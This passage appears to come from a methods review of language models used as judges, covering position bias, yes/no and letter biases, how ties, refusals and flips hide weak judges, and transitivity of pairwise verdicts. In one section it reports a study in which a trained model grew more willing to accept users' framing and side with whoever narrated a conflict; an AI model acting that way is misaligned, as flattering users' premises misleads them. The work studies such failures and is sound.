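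An indifferent model would therefore appear locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas by chance. DeepSeek appeared locked on all 18, far more than that. Opus appeared locked on 11, and an indifferent model would reach at least that many less than 2% of the time. Sonnet's 9 is not significantly more than 6 (p ≈ 0.12), so Won and colleagues treat its case as undetermined.

There is reason to think Sonnet's locks were real too. The floor assumes indifference on every dilemma, but Sonnet's extremity was 0.87 on the nine dilemmas where it wasn't locked, so it must have had a clear preference on nearly all of them. If its nine locks were due to chance, there should be roughly twice as many unlocked dilemmas on which it had no clear preference. A test that used the full split of letters, not just the majority, would settle such cases better, because an indifferent model is extremely unlikely to give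 20 identical answers in a row.

The locks also depended on how the researchers accessed the model. They used typical client software for each provider, then the provider's API without reasoning, then a setting that allowed reasoning. The table gives the number of locked dilemmas, with extremity in brackets.

| Model | Client software | Direct access, no reasoning | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
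| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 (0.34) | 7 (0.66) | 4 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (0.48) | 5 (0.79) | 3 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 (0.06) | no reading | 4 (0.63) |

For Opus and Sonnet, extremity rose only with the move from client software to direct access, and reasoning was off both before and after that move. Allowing reasoning then removed a few more locks but did not raise extremity further. DeepSeek returned nothing without a reasoning budget, so it has no result for direct access with reasoning off.

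Even these last changes are weak evidence of how reasoning affects Opus, because it reasoned in only 127 of its 720 draws at the highest setting, while Sonnet reasoned in 598. DeepSeek changed most, but its access route and reasoning setting changed together, so the access route may account for some of the difference.

The client may influence answers partly through the instructions it adds to each request. When Won and colleagues added generic instructions of this kind under direct access, the average P changed by 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet. Opus's answers still did not match those it gave through the client.

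False locks can also come from the program that reads the answers. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, and the original program counted a stray "A" or "B" in those replies as the model's choice. The lock disappeared with a stricter program.

The study tests choices between values rather than judgements of texts, so we can't infer from Opus's 11 locks how often it would lock when comparing two replies for kindness. The arithmetic still applies, because it requires only two labelled options that swap places. If a judge of kindness were locked, each text would win half its comparisons, which would look like careful neutrality on a leaderboard. The judge's flip rate, however, would be 100%, which would show that it was locked.

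### Attachment to a letter or to the word "yes"

A judge may favour a position, the letter A or the word "yes", or it may tend to agree. Whether swapping the order cancels such a preference depends on what else changes with the order. Let l be the preference for the letter A and y the preference for "yes", both in log-odds. In the first presentation, let the kinder text be A or the subject of the question.

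| Format | Kinder text first | Kinder text second | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which is kinder, A or B?", with A always the first text | d + b + l | d − b − l | d |
| The same question, but each text keeps its letter | d + b + l | d − b + l | d + l |
| "Is this text kinder than the other?", always about the same text | d + b + y | d − b + y | d + y |

In the first format, swapping the order cancels both the bias towards a slot and the bias towards a letter, but researchers can't tell the two apart. A bias towards the first slot could even offset a bias towards the letter B, and the judge would look unbiased until someone changed the labels.

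The other two formats leave part of the bias in the result. If d is −0.5 and the pull towards "yes", y, is 1.5, the log-odds averaged over both orders are +1. With b at 0.4, the judge picks the same wrong text in both orders, so it looks consistent when the order is swapped. Also asking whether the other text is kinder, and averaging over both questions, would cancel the pull towards "yes".

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the pull toward a word, "yes" or "no", from the pull toward a position in the list of options. The study used about 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models to 20 moral dilemmas, 18 of them in the main analysis. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" was listed first. Huang measured each pull as a difference in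 probability, so 1 means that the answer follows the word or position completely.

With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased towards "no" (0.70) and towards the option printed last (0.21). Together these make up the largest overall yes/no bias in the study, though the figures come from fewer usable answers than planned. Swapping the order of the options cancels the bias towards the last option but not the bias towards "no".

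GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost free of bias in the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with A and B and varied which letter stood for which answer, Luna showed a pull of 0.42 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.58) towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The pull reappeared with every other set of labels and at every reasoning setting Huang tried. In the yes/no format, a pull away from the word "yes" may have hidden it.

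A judge with this tendency could agree that the comforting reply is kinder than the blunt one, and then agree that the blunt one is kinder. Swapping the replies' positions and letter labels would not reveal this unless the question were also reversed.

Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its bias towards a particular word remained. Luna's tendency to affirm fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but its overall yes/no bias barely changed, so a test of overall bias alone would not have shown the improvement.

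These biases have the most effect where the model has no strong view. Huang measured each model's view of each dilemma on a graded scale, without yes/no questions, and fitted a curve much like the d and b model. Changing the wording could change a model's answer when its view was near the balance point, but not when its view was strong.

A low average bias can therefore come from a test set of easy cases. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning off had almost no bias even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close for it, so its low bias reflects real robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a low average, but only three dilemmas were close for it, and the fitted curve suggested large biases in opposite directions. Low bias on a kindness test that pairs warm replies with insults would be similarly uninformative.

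Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for a bias towards "yes" or "no" is risky, because the bias can change with the phrasing. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured this bias in models judging stories in several languages. With plain questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", by 0.11 on average. When the questions contained a negation, the direction of the bias changed in 19 of 48 combinations. A preference for the option listed second was smaller, at 0.05, and stayed about the same.

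Huang also tried removing the answer codes. Models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models recorded which course each had chosen. Those two models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the decisions correlated well with the graded scale (a median of 0.87). A judge of kindness could likewise describe the reply it finds kinder. That would remove any bias toward a particular letter or toward "yes", but the judge would still read one reply before the other.

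Changing the slot, letter or question does not remove a bias towards something in the text itself. A preference for long or flattering replies moves with the reply and becomes part of d, so an order swap would not remove the influence of style that Tripathi and colleagues measured.

### Estimating the position bias

Researchers can also estimate b for each judge along with the judge's preferences. DIAL does this by giving each item a score that is the same in every comparison. In its real data, the items are chat models, and each judge compares their responses to many prompts.

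Because the same scores recur across comparisons, DIAL can find b even without showing any pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three score differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. This requires b to be constant across the comparisons.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts on three benchmarks of general response quality, with the responses shown in both orders. For a stress test, they took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the swapped presentations. They then added eight artificial judges that chose the first response 90% of the time. Their predictions of human preferences stayed stable when they estimated a separate order bias, b, for each judge, but predictions that ignored order got worse.

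The same problem arises when a developer usually puts a new model's replies first. But DIAL leaves out ties and acknowledges that a judge may declare more ties in one order than in the other.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate preference for each pair of texts instead of a score for each text. This requires judging each pair in both orders, because a single order reveals only the sum of preference and bias. The method suits cases like the two replies to the doctoral student, which may never appear in another comparison. It also keeps ties as a third verdict and models each human rater's habits. After each new pair, it updates its estimates of the preference and the biases, with a measure of uncertainty.

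In a test with 1,000 simulated pairs, Zhang and colleagues estimated a bias of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for a judge built to favour the first slot. Their measure is half of b, so 1.40 corresponds to b = 2.8. They generated the data from the same kind of model that they fitted, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether real judges meet those assumptions.

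The real data show how much this correction misses. Zhang and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with those of three experts and five crowdworkers who had rated summaries, then predicted the labels of a person whose ratings they had held back.

Adding the model's verdicts to the human ones raised accuracy for experts from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%. Accounting for position bias could not make the judge agree with both groups, because the groups disagreed with each other. A model judging kindness would have the same problem if, say, therapists and students preferred different replies.

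Neither method can correct for a judge that always picks the same slot. If it always picks the first, the data show that b is large but contain almost no information about d.

### Changing how the model reads the texts

An older remedy is meant to prevent position bias inside the judge. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the first reply can affect how the second is processed, but not the reverse. The models also encode how far apart tokens are, so distance from the question can affect how much influence a reply has.

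*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) traced position bias to these two features. Its method, which requires no further training, has the model process each text with equal access to the other and replaces their printed order with one based on how much attention the model gives each. Reversing the texts in the prompt then doesn't change the verdict, so b is zero by design for every pair. This is an advantage over methods that must assume b is constant.

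The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so outside researchers cannot use it on most closed models. Each text still needs a label, such as a letter, and the judge may favour one letter over another. Any preference for length or flattery may also remain. Because the method guarantees that order cannot change the verdict, a flip rate of zero is no longer evidence that the judge has detected anything about kindness.

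## How ties, refusals and contradictions hide what a judge cannot do

Some pairs have no winner even after the judge has seen them in both orders, because it declared a tie, refused to answer or chose a different text each time. The way researchers treat these pairs can make a weak judge look reliable. For example, a judge that always answered "tie" would never identify a better response, but its verdicts would never change with the order. On PRIMEAPE, it would also agree with the human annotators 47.7% of the time, more often than five of the twelve models that Mikhailov and colleagues tested.

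### Why a pair has no winner

A pair can stay unresolved for five different reasons, and some of them are no fault of the judge.

| Reason | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The texts are equal | Two replies offer the doctoral student the same sympathy in slightly different words | The judge declares a tie in both orders, and a small improvement to either reply makes it the winner |
| The criterion does not apply | Two correct answers give the boiling point of water, and the question is which is kinder | People also declare a tie, and the judge can still choose between the same texts on another criterion, such as clarity |
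| The judge cannot tell | One reply misstates what the reviewers wrote, and the judge must say which reply is more honest without seeing the review | People who have read the review agree on a winner, and so does the judge once it has read it |
| The judge refuses | The judge writes that it would be wrong to rank two attempts at comfort | The answer declines in words, and a reworded question may get a verdict |
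| The judge follows the slot | The judge picks whichever reply comes first | Repeated calls return the same slot in both orders |

A judge that cannot tell which reply is more honest may declare a tie, refuse to answer or pick the reply shown first. Its answer alone often doesn't show why it gave that answer. Repeating the same question helps distinguish guessing from position bias, because a judge that guesses at random will vary its answer, while one that always picks the first reply will not.

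A tie can also be ambiguous. In PRIMEAPE, an annotator recorded a tie on safety for two answers to a question about Chris Tucker's first film because neither contained anything sensitive, but two equally harmful answers would have received the same label. Annotators could also choose "I am not sure", while judges who were in doubt had to declare a tie or name a winner. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem when they ranked models on deep ecology in EigenBench. Few of the Reddit questions were about ecology, so the judges declared many ties and the scores had wider margins of error.

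Refusals are harder to study because researchers often group them with other unreadable answers. In PRIMEAPE, a refusal would count as a missing verdict, and so would an answer that copied the template "A/B/Tie" without filling it in. LLaMA-3.1-70B gave readable verdicts 97.9% of the time in the original order but only 71.9% after the swap, and these totals don't show how many of the missing verdicts were refusals. (A pretrained model may also fail to give a verdict simply because it continues the text instead of answering.)

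Leaving out unreadable answers can make a judge look more consistent than it is. Qwen2.5-7B gave readable verdicts in both text orders for 60.4% of its comparisons, and it kept the same verdict in 31.1% of those. It therefore gave the same readable verdict twice in only about 19% of all comparisons.

### How studies record ties and flips

Researchers use different rules for the remaining pairs. If a judge names different winners when the order of the texts is swapped, EigenBench changes both verdicts to ties. If the judge names a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, EigenBench leaves both verdicts unchanged.

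De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, count a pair as resolved only if the judge picks the same text in both orders. They call every other outcome an abstention, including a flip, where the judge picks a different text in each order. The consistency figure in PRIMEAPE counts every verdict that stays the same, so a judge that declares a tie in both orders is scored as consistent.

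Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. The table shows how each rule would treat the results.

| Outcome over both orders | Pairs | EigenBench | *Consistency Is Not Validity* | PRIMEAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner twice | 50 | Two wins | Resolved | Kept |
| Tie twice | 10 | Two ties | Unresolved | Kept |
| One tie and one winner | 20 | One tie, one win | Unresolved | Changed |
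| Different winners | 20 | Two ties | Unresolved | Changed |

The judge declared 40 ties in 200 verdicts (20%), but EigenBench would record 80 (40%). The second rule would leave half the pairs unresolved, and PRIMEAPE would report that the judge kept 60% of its verdicts.

There is a good argument for keeping the single win when the judge picks a text in one order and declares a tie in the other. If the judge declares a tie whenever its log-odds are within a fixed distance of zero, the log-odds for the text it picked were above that distance in one order and at worst that far below zero in the other. Their average is therefore positive, so the judge leans towards that text. This is useful for ranking models, but the pair should not count towards coverage, because the judge did not name the same winner in both orders.

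### What a fitted tie parameter measures

Chang and colleagues also estimate how readily each judge declares a tie. Let θ be the difference between two replies' scores, as the judge sees them. The version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties gives the outcomes these relative weights:

- the kinder reply wins: exp(θ)
- the other reply wins: 1
- tie: λ × exp(θ/2)

The probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights. The tie parameter λ is higher for judges that tie more often. If the replies are equal, the probability of a tie is λ / (λ + 2), so a judge with a λ of 2 ties on half of such pairs.

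Now consider a judge that must always pick a winner and so never declares a tie. Suppose its verdicts follow the earlier model, in which d is the evidence it detects for the kinder reply and b is its position bias. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent draws, multiplying their probabilities gives these relative weights:

- the kinder reply wins twice: exp(2d)
- the other reply wins twice: 1
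- flip: exp(d + b) + exp(d − b) = 2 cosh(b) × exp(d)

Here cosh(b) is the average of exp(b) and exp(−b). If researchers record flips as ties, these weights match the tie model exactly, with θ = 2d and λ = 2 cosh(b). A judge without position bias has a λ of 2, and a judge with b = 2 has a λ of 7.52. The second judge would be recorded as tying on 79% of equal pairs despite never declaring a tie, so λ mixes indecision with contradiction.

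This matters for EigenBench's comparison of people and models. Chang and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the verdicts of eight language models and seven people, including some of the paper's authors. The judges' tie parameters ranged from 0.37 to 7.54, which corresponds to ties on 16% to 79% of pairs when the two replies are equally matched. People's tie parameters were much higher than the language models'.

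A high parameter value could come from a judge that often declares ties or from one that chooses by position. But if people saw each pair in only one order, all their ties were explicit, while the models' ties included verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped. The parameters would then understate how much more readily people declare ties than models do.

Values below 2 also show that the independent-draws model doesn't describe every judge. Under that model, a judge that must pick a winner can't get a value below 2, and allowing ties would only raise the value. Real judges can score lower because they often clearly prefer one text in a particular pair and pick it in both orders, even when the two models being compared are about equally kind on average.

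Recording flips as ties also affects the final ranking. Chang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each model when they calculate how much a judge trusts each one. If a judge compared only two models, position bias would therefore pull each model's share of the judge's trust towards one half, just as it does when researchers average probabilities over the two orders.

### Why resolved accuracy can hide position bias

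Resolved accuracy is the share of correct verdicts among the pairs on which the judge named the same winner twice. The weights above show why it can be misleading. To name the same text twice, the judge must choose it once with its position bias and once against it, so the bias b cancels and the odds of a right answer to a wrong one on these pairs are exp(2d) to 1.

It doesn't cancel in coverage, which is cosh(d) / (cosh(d) + cosh(b)). The table shows the results for d = 0.5.

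| Position bias b | Coverage | Resolved accuracy | Accuracy of single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| 8 | 0.08% | 73.1% | 50.0% |

The judge in the last row almost always picks the text in the same position. It resolves only about 8 pairs in 10,000, but its accuracy on those pairs is the same as that of a judge with no position bias. Even the unbiased judge scores higher on resolved pairs than in single verdicts, because two independent verdicts are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the wrong one.

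Real judges don't sample each verdict independently, and some pairs are easier than others. Suppose a judge always gives its more probable answer, and d is normally distributed across pairs, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Then a pair is resolved only if d is further from zero than b.

| Position bias b | Coverage | Resolved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 82.2% |
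| 2 | 7.3% | 91.5% |

Here the more biased judge looks more accurate. Because of its bias, it resolves only the pairs on which it detects strong evidence, and it is usually right about those. If it were often wrong about them, for example because it took every warm phrase as a sign of kindness, more bias could lower resolved accuracy instead.

When pairs differ in difficulty, independent draws produce a smaller effect of the same kind. If half the pairs have d = 0.5 and half have d = 3, raising b from 0 to 2 increases resolved accuracy from 89.9% to 93.3% and reduces coverage from 72.0% to 47.9%. Two judges' resolved accuracies are therefore comparable only if both judges resolved the same pairs or the comparison accounts for the pairs each did not resolve.

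### A judge that resolved fewer pairs after training

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues give the clearest example of accuracy holding steady while coverage falls. They trained a model to argue about moral dilemmas and used the same model to judge its arguments. Their starting model, which they call "Base", is the instruction-tuned Gemma-4 E4B, so it was already post-trained. They also call it 4B because it has 4.5 billion effective parameters.

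The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*. A larger model extracted each dilemma and wrote its two competing duties as logical statements. A program then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed. The researchers paired each of those 156 with each of five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, to make 780 prompts.

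For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. If swapping the order flipped the verdict, the pair counted as a tie. The training did not directly discourage these flips, because it rewarded the model for its arguments rather than its verdicts.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested whether the judge agreed with people on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments covering 15 topics. Crowdworkers had rated each argument, and the higher-rated one in each pair counted as the human winner. The task concerns argument quality rather than kindness, but people differ in their judgements of both. The researchers tested the 4B judge before and after training, as well as a 31B model that they did not train.

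| Judge | Coverage | Flips | Explicit ties | All unresolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before training | 66.5% | 29.9% | 3.6% | 33.5% |
| 4B after training | 52.7% | 38.5% | 8.8% | 47.3% |
| 31B | 89.3% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 10.7% |

The 31B judge's resolved accuracy was 80.4%, barely above the untrained 4B judge's 78.5%, but the 31B judge resolved many more pairs. It picked the human winner in both orders on about 72% of all pairs, compared with 52% for the 4B judge. Counting each unresolved pair as half right gives accuracies of 77% and 69%, a gap of eight points instead of two.

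The effect of training is even easier to miss. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues looked at the 6,433 pairs that the 4B judge resolved both before and after training. Its accuracy on those pairs was 82.4% before and 82.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. But the share of all pairs that it left unresolved rose from 33.5% to 47.3%.

The published percentages suggest that the judge stopped resolving roughly 3,540 pairs after training. It had been right on about 71% of those pairs, much better than chance, although they were harder than the pairs it resolved both before and after training. The trained judge also resolved about 1,470 pairs that it had not resolved before.

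### Decisive answers that accept the user's framing

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also had the model answer ambiguous moral dilemmas itself, using a benchmark called MoralChoice. Reversing the two options changed 14.3% of its answers before training and 6.6% afterwards. After training, the model therefore changed its answers less often when choosing what to do, but more often when judging arguments, so consistency on one task is poor evidence of consistency on another.

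Its moral judgement did not improve along with its consistency. One test used 1,391 posts in which people asked for advice about everyday conflicts. The researchers gave the model each conflict from both sides and checked whether it agreed with whoever was telling the story. It took both narrators' sides in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards. In another test, its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

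The model also became more likely to accept the way a user framed a problem, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the resulting model as "decisive but pliable". The share of replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5% by the model's own scoring, and from 54.3% to 58.6% when the 31B judge scored the same replies. The two judges' rates are so far apart that only the direction of the change is informative.

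They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to start from the easiest premise available, which is often the one the user supplied. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but a separate experiment fits it. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the original model's prompt, without any training, cut flips to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%. Randomly chosen examples cut flips to 4.3% and raised acceptance to 81.4%.

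The researchers ran each training setup only once, with one size of model. Two variants, one of which used artificial dilemmas instead of literary ones, produced similar gains in consistency but sided with the narrator more often than the main version did.

A judge of kindness could be swayed in the same way. If the doctoral student wrote that the reviewers had been cruel, the judge might accept this and prefer the comforting reply in both orders. Swapping the replies would not reveal the problem, because the student's account stays the same.

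### Reasons that contradict the verdict

A judge can also contradict itself within a single answer by giving reasons that favour one text and then naming the other. To see how often this happens, Mikhailov and colleagues asked judges to explain each verdict before giving it. Members of the research team then read 390 of these explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and had to work out which response the judge preferred.

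The readers flagged a clear contradiction between the reasoning and the stated conclusion in only 1.8% of the explanations. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human label from 2%. Most of the rest were too unclear for them to identify a verdict.

Checking whether a judge's explanation matches its verdict is little help in finding mistakes. When the verdict agreed with the human label, readers could tell which text the judge had chosen from 85% of its explanations, slightly fewer than when the verdict was wrong. If researchers kept only the verdicts that matched their explanations, they would discard right and wrong ones at about the same rate.

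An automatic check can make contradictions seem more common than they are. Mikhailov and colleagues also used a program that infers which preference a passage supports. For the wrong verdicts, the program classified 14% of the explanations as supporting the human label, while the readers classified only 2% that way. Its agreement with the readers ranged from 54% for explanations by Qwen3-32B to 95% for those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low consistency score from such a program may therefore result more from the program misclassifying a particular judge's explanations than from the judge contradicting itself.

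Comparing the judge's reasons with people's reasons may be more useful. By the program's estimate, the judge's explanations covered less of what the annotators had written when its verdict was wrong (average scores of 21 to 23) than when it was right (36 to 39). But the researchers did not check this measure against human readers, and a judge may have good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

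A judge can also be consistent within each answer and still flip often when the order of the texts is swapped. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked for separate verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to settle the issue) as well as an overall verdict. When the untrained 4B judge had a clear overall winner, a separate verdict went to the other argument on at most 1.1% of pairs. Yet it flipped on 29.9% of all pairs. A judge of kindness could make a good case for the comforting reply in one order and for the blunt reply in the other, and someone who read only one of the answers would notice nothing wrong.

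### When leaving a pair unresolved is the right answer

Failing to name a winner is often reasonable, as it may be for the two replies to the doctoral student. Leaving such a pair out of training data may do less harm than labeling it arbitrarily.

Models often name a winner when human annotators declare a tie. On 8.9% of comparisons in PRIMEAPE, the five strongest judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In 57% of those cases, the annotator had declared a tie and the judges had chosen a response. On safety comparisons in Yoruba, human annotators declared ties 92.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini and two large Llama models almost always named a winner there, and agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time.

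Results from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues partly support the view that flips reflect real uncertainty. The 31B judge flipped on 16.6% of pairs when the arguments' human ratings were close, but on only 2.6% when they were far apart. On the close pairs, even its resolved verdicts matched the human winner only 57.1% of the time, so forcing it to choose more often would probably have added many errors.

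The 4B judge fits this account less well. It flipped on 35.1% of the close pairs and on 22.7% of the pairs with the widest gap in ratings, where people had a clear preference. It was right on 93.3% of the wide-gap pairs it resolved. Difficulty can't explain most of the flips on these pairs, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues attribute them to the model's limited capacity.

A user can see a judge's uncertainty from a single tie, but can discover a flip only by asking twice, because each answer confidently names a winner. The prompt in this study told judges to prefer a winner to a tie whenever there was "any meaningful difference", which may have turned some ties into flips. Repeating the test with a prompt that allowed ties more freely would help to settle this. If the flips came from uncertainty, many of them should become ties in both orders, while the clear pairs should keep their winners.

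### What to publish

Readers can tell these cases apart only if researchers publish the outcomes separately. For each judge and each value, a report should give:

- coverage, as a share of all the pairs the judge received
- resolved accuracy, with the source of the reference labels
- ties in both orders, and ties in only one
- refusals, separate from answers that a program could not read
- flips towards the first slot and flips towards the second

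The simplest way to provide most of this is a table with the verdict in one order along the top and the verdict in the other order down the side. Each side needs five categories: first text, second text, tie, refusal and unreadable. Readers could then apply any of the recording rules themselves. A second table, limited to pairs with a known winner and with verdicts labelled right or wrong, would also let them calculate resolved accuracy.

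Existing studies each leave some of this out. Mikhailov and colleagues report flips towards each slot and the share of readable verdicts, but combine repeated ties with repeated winners. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues separate ties from flips, but combine flips towards the first slot with flips towards the second. Chang and colleagues report flips towards each slot, but their test did not allow ties.

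Refusals need particular care because they may cluster on certain topics. A judge that refused to compare replies about bereavement or illness could still score well on the remaining pairs, but that score would leave out some of the cases where kindness matters most.

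## Whether verdicts on three or more texts fit together

A judge can pass the order swap on every pair and still give verdicts that don't form a ranking. Suppose the doctoral student receives three replies:

- **Reply A:** "You poor thing, I'm so sorry. Let your supervisor deal with the reviews and pick the next journal."
- **Reply B:** "I'm sorry. You know this paper better than anyone, and you'll work out what to do with it."
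- **Reply C:** "Cut the claim in your title, keep the second experiment and send it to a smaller journal this month."

If a judge finds reply A kinder than reply B and B kinder than reply C, it should also find A kinder than C. Verdicts that always follow this rule are transitive. If the judge instead finds C kinder than A, its verdicts form a cycle. No ranking of the three replies can agree with all three verdicts, because whichever reply comes first has lost to one of the others.

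### How often chance produces a cycle

Three replies make three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of verdicts. Six of them match the six possible rankings. The other two are cycles, one in each direction. A judge that tosses a fair coin for every pair therefore produces a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

Now suppose that the judge does have a ranking, A then B then C, but gives the wrong verdict on each pair with probability e. A cycle appears if it errs only on A and C, or if it is right only on A and C:

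cycle rate = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A judge that errs on one verdict in ten produces cycles in 9% of triples. This rate should be compared with the 25% that guessing produces.

For a judge with a position lock, whether the verdicts are transitive depends on the order in which researchers show the texts in each pair. Suppose the judge always picks the first text. If researchers show A before B, B before C and C before A, its verdicts form a cycle. If they reverse only the last pair, its verdicts rank the texts A, B, C and look perfectly transitive.

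### Cycle rates in EigenBench

Chang and colleagues counted cycles in the experiment that compared a single judging call with separate reflections on each reply. The table shows the cycle rates beside the flip rates from the same experiment.

| Judge | Single call: flips | Single call: cycles | Separate reflections: flips | Separate reflections: cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 11% | 28% | 6% |
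| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 27% | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 45% | 15% | 27% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 7% | 19% | 3% |

All five judges improved, and their average cycle rate fell from 9% to 4%. With separate reflections, then, the verdicts fitted together more often.

Much of this improvement may reflect the drop in flips. The published formula arranges each triple in a circle, with A before B, B before C and C before A. A cycle then always means that the judge picked the same slot three times, so position bias adds cycles. In the single-call results, ranking the judges by cycle rate gives the same order as ranking them by flip rate.

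A rough calculation suggests that position bias could account for all of the cycles. Suppose the scores of the three replies are drawn independently from one normal distribution, and the judge adds a fixed bonus to whichever reply it reads first. A bonus that flips the verdict on 15% of pairs would produce cycles in about 3% of triples, and one that flips 42% would produce cycles in about 22%. The rates in the table are close to or below those expected under this model. Counting cycles only in triples where the judge picks the same reply in both orders for all three pairs would show whether the judges have any other inconsistency.

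A judge that always picked the longer reply would never produce a cycle, so fewer cycles do not show that the judges became better at recognising a value. Separate reflections may make verdicts consistent in a similar way, because the judge writes its opinion of each reply before it sees the other one. If the judge uses that same opinion in every comparison, its verdicts will tend to agree with one another even when the opinion is wrong.

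### Cycles and inconsistent strengths of preference

The most detailed study of the problem, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, ICML 2025), concerns general quality rather than a value. It used responses from 20 chat models to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged which response followed the instruction better. The researchers ran each comparison twice in each order and averaged the judge's probabilities for the two labels.

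They measured two kinds of inconsistency. The first is hard non-transitivity, in which the winners of the three pairs cannot form a ranking. The second is soft non-transitivity, in which the strengths of preference don't fit together, even if the winners form a ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds multiply along a chain, so a judge that gives A odds of 4 to 1 over B (a probability of 0.80) and B odds of 4 to 1 over C should give A odds of 16 to 1 over C (0.94). If it gives only 0.60, the winners still form a ranking, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores would reproduce the three probabilities.

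For each of the three pairs, Xu and colleagues compared the judge's probability with the one that the other two pairs imply. They measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and averaged it over the three pairs. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the average gap was 0.112 for three models of clearly different ability and 0.143 for three closely matched ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was about 0.26 whichever models were compared.

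The hard measure followed a similar pattern. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models being compared differed clearly and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed between 21% and 23%. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't tell the responses apart and so relied on its biases.

Most of these cases are not cycles. The researchers treated any averaged probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With ties, three pairs have 27 possible sets of outcomes, of which 14 are non-transitive and only two are cycles. In a typical case, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This is reasonable if the differences between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice but together are large enough to notice. Without the tie band, no rate for either judge was above 2.9%. A judge that picked at random among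 "first", "second" and "tie" would be non-transitive on 14/27, or 52%, of triples, so the 25% that coin tosses give is the wrong baseline for the larger figures.

Rates elsewhere vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four judges on summaries and found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. But 33% to 67% of the documents, depending on the judge, had at least one cycle among their summaries. Even eight summaries make 56 triples, so a low rate per triple can still produce cycles in many documents. The cycles were also unevenly spread, and on the worst document for Mistral Small 3.1 they made up 30.4% of triples, more than coin tosses would be expected to give.

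### The part played by position bias

Xu and colleagues separated instructions by whether all three preferences stayed the same when the order of the texts was swapped. Across the four groups of models they examined, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive 180 times. The published counts imply that 178 of these were on instructions where at least one preference changed, and only about two were among the 1,140 cases where all three stayed the same.

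The researchers conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one. They propose that a judge may also apply several hidden criteria, so that similar responses beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Two cases are weak evidence for this. The 178 don't prove that position bias caused the rest either, because verdicts on closely matched responses are more likely both to flip and to be non-transitive.

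Averaging over both orders, rather than showing each pair once in a random order, reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% for the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo. It slightly increased non-transitive cases for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because that model's averaged probabilities bunched around one half and many fell in the tie band.

Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt reduced non-transitivity slightly. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made non-transitivity more common. Allowing explicit ties made both worse.

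### Ranking against one opponent or against all

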